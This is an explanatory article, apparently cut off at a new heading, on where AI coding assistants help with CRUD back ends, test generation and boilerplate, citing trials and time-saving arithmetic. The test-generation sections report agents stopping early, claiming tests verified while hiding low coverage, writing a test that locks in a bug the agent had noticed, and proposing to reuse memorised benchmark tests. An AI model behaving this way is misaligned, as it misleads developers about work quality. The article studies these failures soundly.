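# Where AI coding assistants help in routine software work: CRUD applications, test generation and boilerplate UI

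## What routine software work is and how an AI assistant does it

An AI coding assistant uses a large language model, a system trained on text and source code, to write or change software for a developer. Many people consider these tools most useful for routine work, which follows a known pattern, fits in a brief specification and is easy to check. Business applications require a lot of this work, including back ends that store and retrieve records, automated tests, and standard screens such as forms and lists.

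Suppose an office wants a shared list of bookings for its one meeting room. Staff open a web page, see who has the room and when, and add, move or cancel a booking. Even this very small application needs a database table, four endpoints (server addresses to which the page sends requests), a form, and a file of tests.

A CRUD application mainly creates, reads, updates and deletes records in a database. The acronym dates from the early 1980s. Each operation has its own command in SQL, the usual language for databases, and its own kind of request in HTTP, the protocol of the web.

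| What the user does | Operation | SQL command | HTTP request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Books the room | Create | INSERT | POST /bookings |
| Looks at the week | Read | SELECT | GET /bookings |
| Moves booking 17 | Update | UPDATE | PATCH /bookings/17 |
| Cancels booking 17 | Delete | DELETE | DELETE /bookings/17 |

A developer working by hand types the table definition (a name, a start time and an end time), then writes much the same code four times. Each time, the code takes the fields out of the request, rejects any that are missing or malformed, runs the database command, and returns the result or an error. Most of this is boilerplate, code that a framework or convention requires and that varies little between projects. Perhaps the only lines specific to this office are the ones that stop two bookings from overlapping. Long before language models, programmers reduced boilerplate with frameworks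 that supply defaults and generators that write code from a description of the data. An AI tool saves less typing for a developer who already has those.

The form is another kind of boilerplate, with labelled fields, a button, a message for each possible mistake, a "saving" state, and a list that refreshes afterwards. If the back end does not exist yet, the developer gets the screen's data from a mock, a stand-in for the real component.

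In the test file, each test sets up a starting state, sends a request and compares the response with the expected one. Booking a free slot should succeed, leaving out the end time should fail, and cancelling the same booking twice should produce an error the second time. The typing is repetitive, but choosing the cases and knowing the right answers take thought. Coverage and mutation score are attempts to measure how thoroughly the chosen cases exercise the code. The database table doesn't settle whether a meeting may start at 10:00 if another ends at 10:00, so the developer needs an answer from someone in the office. That person serves as the test oracle, the term for whatever determines the correct result.

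### Autocomplete, chat and agents

An autocomplete assistant suggests the next lines of code while the developer types. *Agentic AI in the Software Development Lifecycle* (Bhati, 2026) credits GitHub Copilot with bringing such tools to most engineers in 2021. Copilot shows its suggestions as "ghost text". The developer presses Tab to accept a suggestion or keeps typing to ignore it, without writing a request (Microsoft, *Advanced GitHub Copilot features*). Once the booking form has a field for the start time, for example, the assistant is likely to suggest one for the end time. A chat assistant answers questions in a side window, such as why a date fails to parse, and can include code in its reply.

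GitHub classes both as assistive because they give advice while a person works. Its agentic features can work without direct supervision, though they typically need a person's approval for sensitive steps such as merging a change. The products overlap, since GitHub says a single Copilot chat window has ask, plan and agent modes.

A coding agent reads a project, edits files, runs commands and tests, and repeats these steps until it judges the task done. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex CLI, an OpenAI agent that runs on the developer's own machine. The software sends the model the user's request and a list of available tools. The model replies with either a final message or a request to use a tool, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. If it requests a tool, the software runs it, adds the output to the text so far and queries the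 model again.

Suppose the developer asks an agent to reject overlapping bookings and to add tests for the rule. A run might go as follows.

1. Read. The agent searches the project for "bookings" and opens the create and update endpoints, the table definition and the existing tests.
2. Plan. It lists the changes: a query that looks for clashes, an error response, two new tests. The developer may correct the list before any code changes.
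3. Edit. It changes the files, preferably in small pieces that a person can review.
4. Run. It runs the whole test suite and reads the output.
5. Repair. An old test fails, because a booking moved by ten minutes now clashes with itself. The agent excludes the booking from its own comparison and runs the tests again.

*AI Agent Systems* (2026) recommends nearly this sequence for coding agents. Anthropic's guide to a rival agent, *How Claude Code works*, shortens it to gathering context, taking action and verifying results.

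In Bolin's account, the loop ends when the model produces a message instead of another tool request, so the model's own output determines when a run ends. Anthropic's *Best practices* advises users to supply a test, a build or a screenshot comparison, because without one "looks done" is the only signal available. A passing test suite is a better signal but still an imperfect one, because an agent that has guessed wrongly about the meeting at 10:00 can write the same mistake into both the rule and its test, and the test will still pass.

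People still make many of the decisions. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. Users made about 70% of the planning decisions (what to do, what counts as finished), and Claude made about 80% of the execution decisions (which files to change, what code to write). Each prompt led to around ten actions on average. A model classified the decisions from transcripts, and Anthropic could not see whether anyone later used the code.

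### Why routine work might suit these tools

Four explanations are plausible. They are hypotheses, and the evidence has to test them.

One possible explanation is that the models have seen similar code before. Bhati notes that developers trained the early code models on large collections of public source code. Those collections presumably contain many programs similar to a booking list. If familiarity explains the advantage, the advantage should be smaller in a company that uses an in-house framework or a rare language.

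Short specifications may matter as much. *Agentic AI for Software* (2025) calls deciphering developer intent the core difficulty in software engineering, and a request for a cancel button leaves little intent to decipher. Some indirect support comes from outside programming. In *GDPval*, a test of AI models on professional tasks from 44 occupations, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) cut the instructions to 42% of their original length on average. OpenAI's GPT-5 did worse with the shorter instructions because it struggled to work out the missing context.

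Routine software work also follows strong conventions. A web framework often determines where an endpoint goes, what its file is called and how it reports an error, so a model has fewer choices to get wrong and a reviewer knows where to look.

The last explanation is that routine work is easy to check, and software is unusual in this respect even among digital jobs. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that version control shows exactly which lines changed, tests serve as a partial specification, and developers can often reverse a failed change, though it adds that checking remains incomplete. Claude Code can undo its edits to files, but Anthropic warns that it cannot undo actions on remote systems, including databases. This limit matters for CRUD work, where a mistaken deletion from the live booking table would be harder to correct than a bad file edit.

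These properties usually occur together, so it is hard to tell which of them makes an assistant useful. A standard endpoint, for example, is familiar, short to describe, conventional and easy to try out. Tests and screens separate the properties a little. Test code is highly conventional, but running a test does not establish whether its expected answer is right. A form is quick to look at, but looking at it does not show whether it works with a screen reader.

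Practitioners generally consider AI agents suitable for simple, well-defined work. In the survey behind *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025), 33 responses called agents suitable for simple tasks and one called them unsuitable. For well-defined plans, 28 called them suitable and two unsuitable. Mandl and Mandl (2026), in *AI-driven Software Development*, also say visible gains are common in standardised tasks with clear quality criteria, although they offer no measurements of their own. They expect effort to shift from writing code to checking and integrating it, which is a reason to measure the time spent on all three.

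### The time account

A simple sum does the counting:

*Saving = time by hand − (specifying + waiting + checking + chance of failure × repair time)*

Specifying means writing the request. Waiting counts only when the developer has nothing else to do meanwhile. Checking includes reading the change and trying it out. The last term is the average time spent fixing drafts that fail the check.

The idea that checking an assistant's code takes time is older than coding agents. *Reading Between the Lines*, a 2022 study of programmers using Copilot, treated verifying suggestions as a separate activity that takes up part of the working session. *When to Show a Suggestion?* (2023) proposed withholding a Copilot suggestion whenever verifying and editing it would take longer than writing the code. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) extends the idea to whole tasks.

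In an invented example, a developer needs 60 minutes to write a booking endpoint by hand. With an agent, the developer spends 5 minutes writing the request, 3 minutes waiting and 12 minutes checking the draft. One draft in four fails and needs 40 minutes of repair.

5 + 3 + 12 + 0.25 × 40 = 30 minutes, a saving of 30.

The other task also takes 60 minutes by hand, but it is subtle because weekly bookings must stay at the right hour for colleagues in several time zones when the clocks change. Explaining the task to the assistant takes 15 minutes, waiting for a draft takes 5 and checking it takes 35, and half the drafts fail.

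15 + 5 + 35 + 0.5 × 40 = 75 minutes, a loss of 15.

Checking accounts for 23 of the 45 minutes between the two totals. The cases also differ in how often drafts can fail before the agent loses time. The endpoint would break even if every draft failed, since 20 minutes of overhead plus 40 of repair equals the 60 minutes it takes by hand. The time-zone change breaks even only if no more than one draft in eight fails, and a flawless agent would save just 5 minutes on it. Lijo derives a maximum speedup for any model, however good, equal to the time by hand divided by the time for specifying, waiting and checking. For the endpoint, that maximum is threefold.

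Patwardhan and colleagues calculated that GPT-5 alone produced its drafts 90 times faster than the experts did the work. Once an expert reviewed each draft and redid the unsatisfactory ones, the gain fell to 1.12 times with one attempt and 1.39 times with repeated attempts. With the weaker GPT-4o, a single attempt left the expert slower than working unaided. Newer models have replaced both, so these failure rates are out of date, and it is pessimistic to assume that an expert redoes every failed draft from scratch. Review time is harder to reduce. An expert took 404 minutes to do a typical task and 109 minutes to review a draft, so Lijo calculates that GPT-5 could speed up that workflow by at most about 3.6 times.

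The total leaves out time spent later on failures that the check didn't find. A developer repairs only the failures the check finds, so the quickest way to improve the figures is to check less. If the developer in the endpoint example skips the check, the task takes 8 minutes instead of 30, and a quarter of the endpoints are released broken. Assuming the check would have caught them all, skipping it saves time overall only if a broken endpoint takes less than 88 minutes to deal with later (22 minutes saved divided by 0.25). Lijo calls this figure the break-even defect cost and proposes that studies report it whenever a tool is both faster and more error-prone.

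Misplaced trust makes reviewers more likely to skip checks, at least when the reviewer is an AI model. Lijo had a model review short financial briefs, some of which contained a wrong figure. When he told it that 3% of drafts were wrong, though the true rate was 30%, it let an error through in 22.5% of the briefs. When he told it the true rate, it made about seven more look-ups out of a possible nine and let no errors through. The experiment had no human reviewers, so it is only suggestive about developers. It is more relevant to teams that let one agent check another's code.

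### What each kind of evidence can answer

No one method measures every term in the account. Trials of unaided output come closest to measuring the chance of failure. Timed experiments measure completion time, the time a developer spends on a task from start to accepted result, and so capture most of the sum. When each task is done only once, with or without the tool, they yield an average. Lijo shows that this design cannot show how much time the tool saved on any particular task, and gives only wide limits for the share of tasks on which it helped.

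Selection effects can also distort results when the people or tasks in a study differ from those left out. This problem is greatest in evidence from everyday use, where developers choose which jobs to give an agent. The setting matters too, since controlled experiments report the largest productivity effects among the studies that Bhati compares.

| Kind of evidence | Question it can answer | Main weakness |
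|---|---|---|
| Trials of what a tool produces unaided | How often does the result work, and what goes wrong when it does not? | No developer takes part, so specifying and checking cost nothing |
| Timed experiments with developers | How much does average completion time change when developers may use the tool? | The clock usually stops before missed errors come to light |
| Records from repositories and firms | Do teams finish more changes, and does faster coding shorten total delivery time? | Teams that adopt AI may differ from those that do not, and lines of code are a poor measure of output |
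| Surveys and interviews | Which tasks do developers hand over, and where do they feel the benefit? | People can misjudge how much time they saved |
| Accounts of single jobs | What did one person or team manage, and where did the hours go? | Successes are likelier to reach print than failures |

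## Trials of AI-written tests

Researchers can run and score a generated test suite without a developer's help, so tests work well for trials of unaided AI output. The usual scores measure different things, so a suite can do perfectly on one and poorly on another.

### From a coverage plan to a test suite

Before writing any tests, the developer or agent draws up a coverage plan listing the behaviours, branches and edge cases that the tests must exercise.

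1. List. Search the requirement for behaviours and the code for branches, the points where it can take one path or another.
2. Write. Give each item at least one test, with an input and an expected result.
3. Run. Repair the tests that fail through their own mistakes, bearing in mind that a failure may also mean the code is wrong.
4. Read the coverage report, which marks the lines and branches that no test executed.
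5. Fill the gaps with further tests.
6. Review the expected values against the requirement, since the program's own output may be wrong.

Suppose a shop charges 5 for shipping but ships free if the customer is a member or the order total is at least 50. The rule takes three lines of code.

```
if member or total >= 50:
    return 0
return 5
```

An assistant writes two tests. A non-member with a total of 60 should pay nothing, and a non-member with a total of 10 should pay 5. Together the tests execute every line, so line coverage is 100%. The decision comes out true in one test and false in the other, so branch coverage is 100% as well. (Some tools count each half of the condition separately, and those would report that no test involves a member.)

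Mutation testing is more demanding. A tool makes small changes to the code, one at a time, and reruns the tests on each altered copy, called a mutant. The mutation score is the share of mutants that make at least one test fail. The table gives the shipping charge each of four mutants would produce, with wrong charges in bold.

| Version of the code | 60, non-member | 10, non-member | 50, non-member | 10, member |
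|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| "At least 50" becomes "more than 50" | 0 | 5 | **5** | 0 |
| The member rule disappears | 0 | 5 | 0 | **5** |
| "Or" becomes "and" | **5** | 5 | **5** | **5** |
| The standard charge becomes 0 | 0 | **0** | 0 | 0 |

The original two tests, in the first two columns of charges, miss the "more than 50" mutant and the one without the member rule, so their mutation score is 50% despite full coverage. Adding tests for a non-member with a total of exactly 50 and a member with a total of 10 catches both mutants and raises the score to 100%. A careful test plan would have included these cases from the start, because the requirement mentions members and the charge changes at 50. On real code, a perfect score is often impossible because some mutants behave the same as the original.

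### Three agents against existing suites

In *Can Coding Agents Write and Transpile Unit Tests?*, Pasternak, Langley and colleagues (2026) removed the human-written tests from 240 open-source projects and had coding agents write new ones. There were 80 projects each in Python, C++ and Rust, none longer than 10,000 lines. The researchers renamed identifiers and deleted most documentation to make it harder for a model to recognise a project from its training data. They also cut off network access. The agents were Claude Code with Claude Opus 5, Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol, and the Cursor editor's agent with Cursor-Grok 4.6. The researchers told them to write a suite that a maintainer would accept, include error paths and edge cases, and stop once everything passed.

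Besides line coverage and mutation score, the study measured how many important behaviours and edge cases each test suite exercised. Another model, Kimi K3, listed these for each project based on the project's public functions, and the researchers scored all of each project's suites against the same list.

| Average over all 240 projects | Claude Code | Cursor | Codex | Existing human suites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
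| Line coverage | 92.6% | 91.3% | 87.3% | 76.2% |
| Mutation score | 81.8% | 77.6% | 72.4% | 62.5% |
| Behavioural coverage | 89.6% | 88.8% | 82.5% | 59.9% |
| Edge-case coverage | 88.5% | 84.1% | 71.8% | 46.1% |
| Tests written | 299 | 162 | 47 | 263 |
| Generation time | 20 minutes | 10 minutes | 2 minutes | not measured |

All three agents beat the human suites on every kind of coverage, with the widest margins on edge cases. The lead depended heavily on project size. On the 90 small projects, of up to 1,000 lines, Codex had a mutation score of 83.7%, against 67.4% for the human suites. On the 60 large ones, of 5,000 to 10,000 lines, Codex's score fell to 54.6%, slightly below the human figure of 56.6%, while Claude Code reached 75.2%. The agents also scored higher on the 80 Python projects (79% to 89%) than on the 80 in C++ (65% to 75%).

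The human-written suites are a weaker baseline than they may look, because maintainers wrote them for their own purposes and were not asked to cover every behaviour on a list. Pasternak and colleagues also note that company suites are often more mature than the ones they measured. The results suggest only that an agent can quickly produce a more thorough suite than many small open-source projects have.

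The agent doesn't necessarily save the same amount of time. Generation time counts as waiting in the time account, and nobody timed the human authors, so the trial can't show how much time was saved (developers' own estimates come from surveys). Someone must also read the tests. At an assumed 30 seconds per test, reviewing Codex's 47 tests would take about 24 minutes and Claude Code's 299 about two and a half hours. Claude Code's suite has a mutation score 9 points higher, but some of its tests are useless. When the researchers replaced function bodies with stubs that do nothing, 13.5% of Claude Code's tests still passed, compared with 8.1% of Codex's and 10.7% of the human ones.

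The agents did less well at translating tests than at writing them. The researchers produced Rust versions of 50 of the C++ projects and asked the agents to translate the tests too, as companies must also do when they migrate old systems. Average line coverage fell from 74.7% for the original suites to between 61% and 65% for the translations. In 55% of the projects, the translated suite caught fewer mutants than the original. Suites that an agent wrote from scratch, using the Rust code, nearly always did at least as well as the translations.

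### Stopping early and choosing easy paths

An agent that stops when its tests pass may leave much of the code untested. Pasternak and colleagues examined 675 runs of Codex, three on each of 225 projects, and found that Codex never measured coverage in 55.7% of the runs. In these cases it ran its tests, fixed the failures and stopped, skipping the fourth and fifth steps of the plan above. In 15.3% of the runs, it left relevant source code unread or knowingly skipped behaviour it could have tested.

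The researchers then tried instructions that closely resemble a coverage plan. Codex had to first list every source file and public function, then derive expected results independently of the output, measure coverage and fill important gaps. On a subset of 41 projects, line coverage rose from 92.2% to 96.4% and the mutation score from 70.0% to 73.6%. These gains are modest but required only a change in instructions. Chance may explain part of them, because the comparison is between one run and the average of three.

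Smaller models stop much sooner. *SCATE* (Gu, Nashid and Mesbah, 2026) describes agents that test simple methods, avoid complicated logic and end the task early, even when told to maximise coverage. In its example, Google's command-line agent Gemini CLI wrote tests for a Java class that interprets command-line options, then reported that it had generated and verified them. It gave the coverage figures, 42% of lines and 31% of branches, only when the user asked.

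SCATE is a supervising program that takes the user's place in that exchange. After each round, it checks the coverage and chooses one of three actions: let the agent continue, give it an analysis of the untested paths, or stop. It uses the coverage gained and the money spent in earlier rounds to learn which action is worthwhile. The main trial, run between April and June 2026, used Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite on 80 Java classes that the researchers picked for their complexity.

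| Average per class | Line coverage | Branch coverage | Mutation score | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pass | 50.5% | 43.8% | not reported | 1.5 minutes |
| Eight passes, same prompt | 77.3% | 70.2% | 59.6% | 16.5 minutes |
| SCATE, 7.9 passes on average | 82.8% | 74.7% | 64.7% | 15.1 minutes |

SCATE's headline result is a 31-point gain in branch coverage over a single pass, but asking the agent eight times without a supervisor achieves 26 of those points. With Claude Code and Claude Haiku 4.5, the supervisor added only about 6 points to line and branch coverage. The practical lesson is to measure coverage after the first attempt and ask again.

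The 31% run is a poor guide to what a leading agent would do in late 2026, because it used a small model on a difficult class. A standard endpoint also has far fewer paths than an option parser. But the Codex traces show the same habit in a much stronger model, where it reduces coverage less and is easier to overlook.

Another remedy is to divide the work between agents. *Multi-Agent LLM Collaboration for Unit Test Generation via Human-Testing-Inspired Workflows* (Zhang, Shang and colleagues, 2026) describes TestAgent, in which a planner lists what to test, a generator writes and repairs the tests, and a reviewer checks the result and suggests additions. All three can consult a map of how the project's parts depend on one another. Using GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, TestAgent reached a mutation score of 83.7% on six open-source Java projects. Removing only the reviewer lowered the score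 to 77.6%, while removing only the map lowered it to 66.1%.

Zhang and colleagues also tested the system on 658 methods from four company projects. It reached 84.2% line coverage, 82.1% branch coverage and a mutation score of 55.4%. EvoSuite, an older generator that uses no language model, reached 65.6%, 64.2% and 36.9%. The company had never published the code, so the model's training data is unlikely to have included the projects' tests.

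Most of the drop in mutation score probably comes from the model rather than from industrial code being much harder to test. The company trial used Qwen3-30B, a small open-weight model that scored only 60.4% on the open-source projects. The suite executed 84% of the lines but missed nearly half of the deliberate faults, much as the two shipping tests did.

### Tests that depend on mocks

A test can also run the right lines but miss the part most likely to fail because a mock has replaced it. For the meeting-room bookings, a mock could stand in for the database and always indicate that the room is free. The test would be fast and repeatable, but it could not catch an error in the real query for overlapping bookings. CRUD code spends much of its work exchanging data with the database, so heavy mocking makes its tests much less useful.

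Agents add mocks more often than other contributors do. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (Hora and Robbes, 2026) examined 1.2 million commits (recorded sets of code changes) from 2025 in 2,168 Python, JavaScript and TypeScript repositories. Agents changed test files in 23% of their commits, compared with 13% for other contributors. When agents changed tests, 36% of their commits added a mock, compared with 26% for other contributors. Agents relied mainly on mocks in the narrow sense, while other contributors also widely used fakes, which are simplified working replacements, such as an in-memory database, that preserve more of the real behaviour.

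The study counted mocks but did not measure how many were unnecessary. It searched for new names containing words such as "mock", "stub" or "fake", a method that a manual check found to be 94% precise. Agents may also have worked on parts of the projects that need more mocks. The comparison group may include code that people wrote with an autocomplete assistant, which leaves no trace in the commit record. The title's question about over-mocking remains open, but the difference is large enough to justify reviewers checking what each new mock replaces. Hora and Robbes recommend putting rules about mocking in the instruction file that an agent reads at the start of a session.

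### The oracle problem

Coverage and mutation scores are both measured against the existing code, even if it is wrong. Suppose the developer misread "at least 50" in the shipping rule as "more than 50". An assistant that infers the rule from the code will write a test in which a non-member with a total of 50 pays 5. The test passes, and it even improves the mutation score because it fails on the mutant with the correct condition, "at least 50".

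This is a case of the oracle problem, the difficulty of establishing the correct result for a test. Researchers noticed early that language models tend to take the expected result from the code being tested. *Can we find bugs using LLM-generated oracles?* (2024) reported a model that rejected a correct expected value because the faulty method returned something else.

 *Can we find bugs using LLM-generated oracles?* (2024) reported a model that rejected a correct expected value because the faulty method returned something else.

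More recent models still do this. *On the risk of coding before testing* (Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis, 2026) compared two ways of having a model write tests for faulty solutions to short programming tasks. Tests written in the same conversation as the faulty code exposed about 14% of the faults, while tests written in a new conversation from only the task description exposed 25%. Line coverage was between 95% and 99% in both cases, so a coverage report would not have revealed the difference.

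Giving the model the description alongside the code hardly helped, and neither did asking it to reason step by step or verify its tests. The five models were small or older, including GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, and the researchers had filtered out the easiest faults, so detection rates would probably be higher for leading models on ordinary bugs. The gap between the arrangements is the more useful result because it appeared in all five models.

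In *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026) studied such tests on 145 pull requests from the scientific and data-analysis projects SciPy, Qiskit and pandas. They planted faults that the projects' own tests missed. They then gave a model the old code and the faulty new code, and had it revise its test until the test passed and covered the changed lines, or until the model ran out of attempts.

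Depending on the project, 8% to 17% of the generated tests confirmed the fault, meaning that they passed on the faulty code and failed on the correct version. Only 2.4% to 4.8% revealed the fault by failing on the faulty code, and ordinary generators would have discarded these tests because they keep only tests that pass. Most of the remaining tests did not distinguish between the two versions.

These percentages apply only to code that already contains a fault and to a developer who accepts every test unread, so they don't measure the share of all AI-written tests that are wrong. After several further changes to the projects, 83% to 91% of the fault-confirming tests still passed only on the faulty code. A developer who eventually fixes such a fault will see a test fail and must work out whether the fix or the test is mistaken, which can use up time saved earlier by not reading the tests.

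An agent may even identify a fault and then write a test that requires the faulty result. In one Codex run that Pasternak and colleagues describe, the model wrote that a geometry library calculated the area of a circle as 2πr² instead of πr². The finished suite still required an area of 8π for a circle of radius 2, instead of the correct 4π, and all 104 tests passed. The instructions required a passing suite and prohibited changes to the source code, but the agent could have met both conditions by leaving that test out. The researchers found failures involving expected values in 11.1% of the 675 runs.

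### Where the right answer can come from

One response to the oracle problem is to have the assistant write tests from the requirement without giving it the code. The improvement in fault detection from 14% to 25% supports this approach, but three in four faults still went undetected. In *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026), the corrected suites detected at most about 30% of faults, even with a written specification and inputs known to trigger the fault. That study also kept only the most challenging faults, so its figure is a low estimate for everyday work.

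In *Benchmarking LLM Agents for Behaviorally Adequate Test Generation from Software Requirements*, Qi, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried the approach on eight whole open-source projects, three of them e-commerce systems, using a benchmark of 5,086 requirements. Each requirement is a short scenario with a starting situation, an action and an outcome. For the shop, one might read "given a non-member with a total of 50, when the customer checks out, then shipping is free." The agent writes a test from the scenario and the names of the functions to call, without seeing the code that implements the behaviour. The researchers then run the test on the real program and compare it with the developers' test.

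The best combination, Codex with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, produced a passing test for 82.8% of the requirements. Only 33.8% of its tests both passed and caught every mutant that the developers' test caught, a strict standard that a test fails by missing a single mutant. GPT-6 Sol cost 4.9 times as much in the same agent and reached 31.3%.

Vague requirements were the main obstacle. Across the combinations tested, 90% to 99% of the tests that passed but were incomplete fell short where the scenario described the starting situation ambiguously or didn't state the expected outcome. A short request may be enough to build an endpoint by convention and still leave out facts that a good test needs. This complicates the idea that routine work suits AI because it needs only a short specification.

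Models can follow a clearly stated business rule. In *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions*, Ma (2026) took ten real bugs in a Java library and wrote out the intended behaviour in each case as a business requirement. Ma then asked five models to give the expected results from these requirements, without showing them the code. Their answers agreed more closely with the requirements than with the program under test. Accuracy varied widely between bugs and between models, and ten bugs are too few to show which kinds of rule lead to errors.

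Mutation testing can find behaviour that no test protects, although it cannot establish that an expected value is right, as the shipping fault shows. Meta has used it at scale. *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta* (Foster, Harper and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called ACH that starts from a concern, such as a past privacy bug. A model plants similar faults in existing code, and the system then tries to write tests for the faults that current tests miss. Engineers see only tests that build, pass reliably on the present code and catch a fault that no other test catches.

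Between October and December 2024, ACH used Llama 3.1 70B to produce 571 such tests from 10,795 Android classes. Nearly half, 277, added no line coverage, so a team that judged tests by coverage alone would have discarded them. Engineers reviewed 191 tests and accepted 140, or 73%. WhatsApp engineers accepted 50 of 91, and Messenger engineers accepted 90 of 100, though researchers had pre-screened half of the Messenger tests. The engineers tended to reject tests that covered only trivial code or used outdated functions. They considered only 36% relevant to privacy, the stated aim, but accepted many of the others for different benefits. The acceptance rate is encouraging because it shows that people who know the code found most of the tests useful, but it doesn't prove that each expected value is right.

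The remaining option is human judgement, and Meta has since looked for ways to need little of it. *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta* (Becker, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes generating tests that pass on the existing code and fail on a proposed change. Such a failure proves only that behaviour has changed, so the engineer who wrote the change only has to say whether the difference was intended. In the shop example, a test might show that an order totalling exactly 50 used to ship free and now costs 5 to ship.

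The researchers analysed 22,126 generated tests and used rules and AI judges to filter out likely false alarms, which cut the human review load by about 70%. During roughly six weeks in autumn 2025 they contacted 41 engineers. Eight confirmed a real bug, and four of those bugs would have caused serious failures. Engineers said that dismissing a false alarm took a few minutes. Even at five minutes each, the other 33 would have spent less than three hours in total, not counting the researchers' time and the computing cost. The method needs a correct earlier version, so it does not help with a rule that was wrong from the beginning.

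TestAgent's results appear much better. After three models voted on whether each failing test exposed a fault in the code, Zhang and colleagues confirmed 154 of the 167 suspected bugs, or 92%. But two of the researchers made these judgements, whereas at Meta the engineers responsible for the changes did. About 70% of the confirmed bugs involved poor handling of invalid input, and a project's maintainers might not agree that their code has to handle all of it.

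Developers sometimes already know what result a test should expect. *LLM vs. Human Unit Tests* (2026) compared generated and human-written tests on real Python bugs and found nearly equal coverage but very different success at detecting faults. It recommends generating tests during a bug fix, when the model can use information about the bug. Many CRUD tests are similarly easy to check because the expected results are conventional, such as an error when a form is missing a required field. Tests of business rules take longer to check, and someone may have to ask the shop what should happen at exactly 50.

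### How to read a test-generation benchmark

Scores for coding agents depend on the model and on the harness, the software that supplies the model's tools, manages its context and runs its loop. *Toward Evidence-Based Agentic Software Engineering* (Baltes and Treude, 2026) reviews 146 peer-reviewed papers from 2025 and 2026 to see how well they report the model and harness used. The papers cover agentic coding in general and contain 325 experiments.

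| What the paper reports | Experiments, out of 325 |
|---|---|
| The version of every model | 238 |
| What a session cost | 165 |
| How much repeated sessions varied | 93 |
| Any check for test material in the training data | 49 |
| A full record of every attempt | 31 |
| The exact version of every harness | 15 |
| When the experiments took place | 5 |

The gaps matter because these products change quickly. Baltes and Treude cite a comparison of 35 releases of one agent, Qwen Code, all running the same model. The amount of text the agent processed per task grew by about 70%, but it solved no more tasks. A score without a date and a harness version may therefore describe software that nobody runs any more. AI models did most of the review's annotation and read only the papers, so some of the missing details may be in the linked code.

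Many studies also change the model and the harness together. Of the 226 experiments that compared harnesses, 115 included a comparison that changed both, and 35 never varied the harness alone. The 240-project trial has the same problem, as Pasternak and colleagues acknowledge. Claude Code's lead over Codex might come from Claude Opus 5, from the software around it, or from spending ten times longer. The figures are still useful to someone choosing between the complete products if the versions match, but OpenAI and Anthropic have both released newer models since.

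Familiarity with the test material is harder to rule out. Despite the renaming, Codex sometimes identified a project before reading its code, and in one run it proposed using its knowledge of the original tests for PyJWT, a widely used login library. Pasternak and colleagues also cite an experiment in which 12 models averaged a 48.4% success rate on functions whose tests may have leaked into training data, and 12.7% on functions whose tests had not. The two sets may also differ in difficulty, but the gap is large enough to justify giving extra weight to trials on unpublished code.

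A team can run a small trial of that kind by putting a past bug back into one of its own modules, having the agent write tests from the requirement, and checking whether any of them fails because of the bug. It can also time the review, which almost none of these benchmarks measure.

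## Trials of AI-built CRUD back ends

Tests cover only the behaviour that somebody thought to test, and some requirements of a CRUD back end are easy to overlook. Suppose a company wants employees to be able to log in to its staff website and write, edit and delete private notes. The feature has seven parts. Much of the code in each part follows a pattern, but each part also involves a decision that only the company can make.

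| Part | What follows a pattern | What depends on the business |
|---|---|---|
| Data model | A table with a number, a text and a date | Whether a note belongs to one person or a team |
| Migration | Adding a column to the table | What to put in that column for notes that already exist |
| Validation | Rejecting an empty or malformed field | How long a note may be |
| Endpoints | Four requests and their replies | Which fields a reply may reveal |
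| Login | Passwords and sessions, which most frameworks supply | Who may have an account |
| Permissions | The code that performs a check | Who may read, change or delete which note |
| Error handling | Standard error codes | Whether a note should still save if a notification about it fails |

A migration is a script that changes an existing database to fit a new data model. An agent can quickly write one that adds an owner field to each note, and the script will run without trouble on an empty test database. But the live database contains older notes with no owner, and someone must decide whose they are.

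An agent can fill most of these gaps with a sensible default. This is riskiest for permissions, because a wrong default produces no error message.

### A note that anyone can read

Suppose the developer asks for an endpoint that returns a note by its number to users who have logged in. A plausible result, in simplified code, is:

```
GET /notes/{number}
    if not logged_in: return 401
    note = database.find(number)
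    if note is None: return 404
    return note
```

In the first of three ordinary tests, Ana asks for her own note and gets it. In the second, she asks for a note that doesn't exist and gets a 404 ("not found"). In the third, a visitor who has not logged in gets a 401. All three pass, and together they execute every line and both outcomes of each condition.

But Ben can log in, change the number in the address from 17 to 18, and read Ana's note. The code does what the developer asked, since the request never mentioned owners. Mutation testing would not reveal the problem either, because it alters code that exists and this endpoint has no ownership check to alter. The test that catches the fault needs two users:

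```
def test_ben_cannot_read_anas_note():
    note = create_note(owner=ana, text="Ask for a raise")
    response = log_in(ben).get(f"/notes/{note.number}")
    assert response.status == 404
```

It fails on the code above because Ben receives the note. Adding one condition fixes this by making the database look for a note with both that number and that owner. A 404 is safer than a "forbidden" reply, which would confirm to Ben that the note exists. The endpoints for changing and deleting notes need the same test.

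Security specialists call this flaw broken object-level authorization, or an insecure direct object reference. *Suspected Until Inspected* (2026) reports that it ranks first among the risks for programming interfaces listed by OWASP, a web security organisation. The wider category, broken access control, has led OWASP's general list since 2021. People made this mistake long before coding agents existed. *ABSENTIA* (2026) reports that in November 2025 such a flaw in the reviewing system of ICLR, a machine learning conference, exposed the identities of authors and reviewers for more than 10,000 submissions.

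*ABSENTIA* also explains why automated scanners tend to miss the flaw. In an SQL injection, an attacker hides database commands in an input field. Scanners can look for the path from input to database using rules written once for each language. A missing permission check leaves no such path, and whether the code is wrong depends on who may see what, which differs between applications. The same endpoint would be correct in the meeting-room application, where all staff may see all bookings.

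A code review by a second model is not a dependable substitute for the test. *Suspected Until Inspected* notes that AI reviewers can change their verdict from one run to the next, or when someone renames a variable, and may accept code that only appears to perform a check.

### Back ends that work but are not secure

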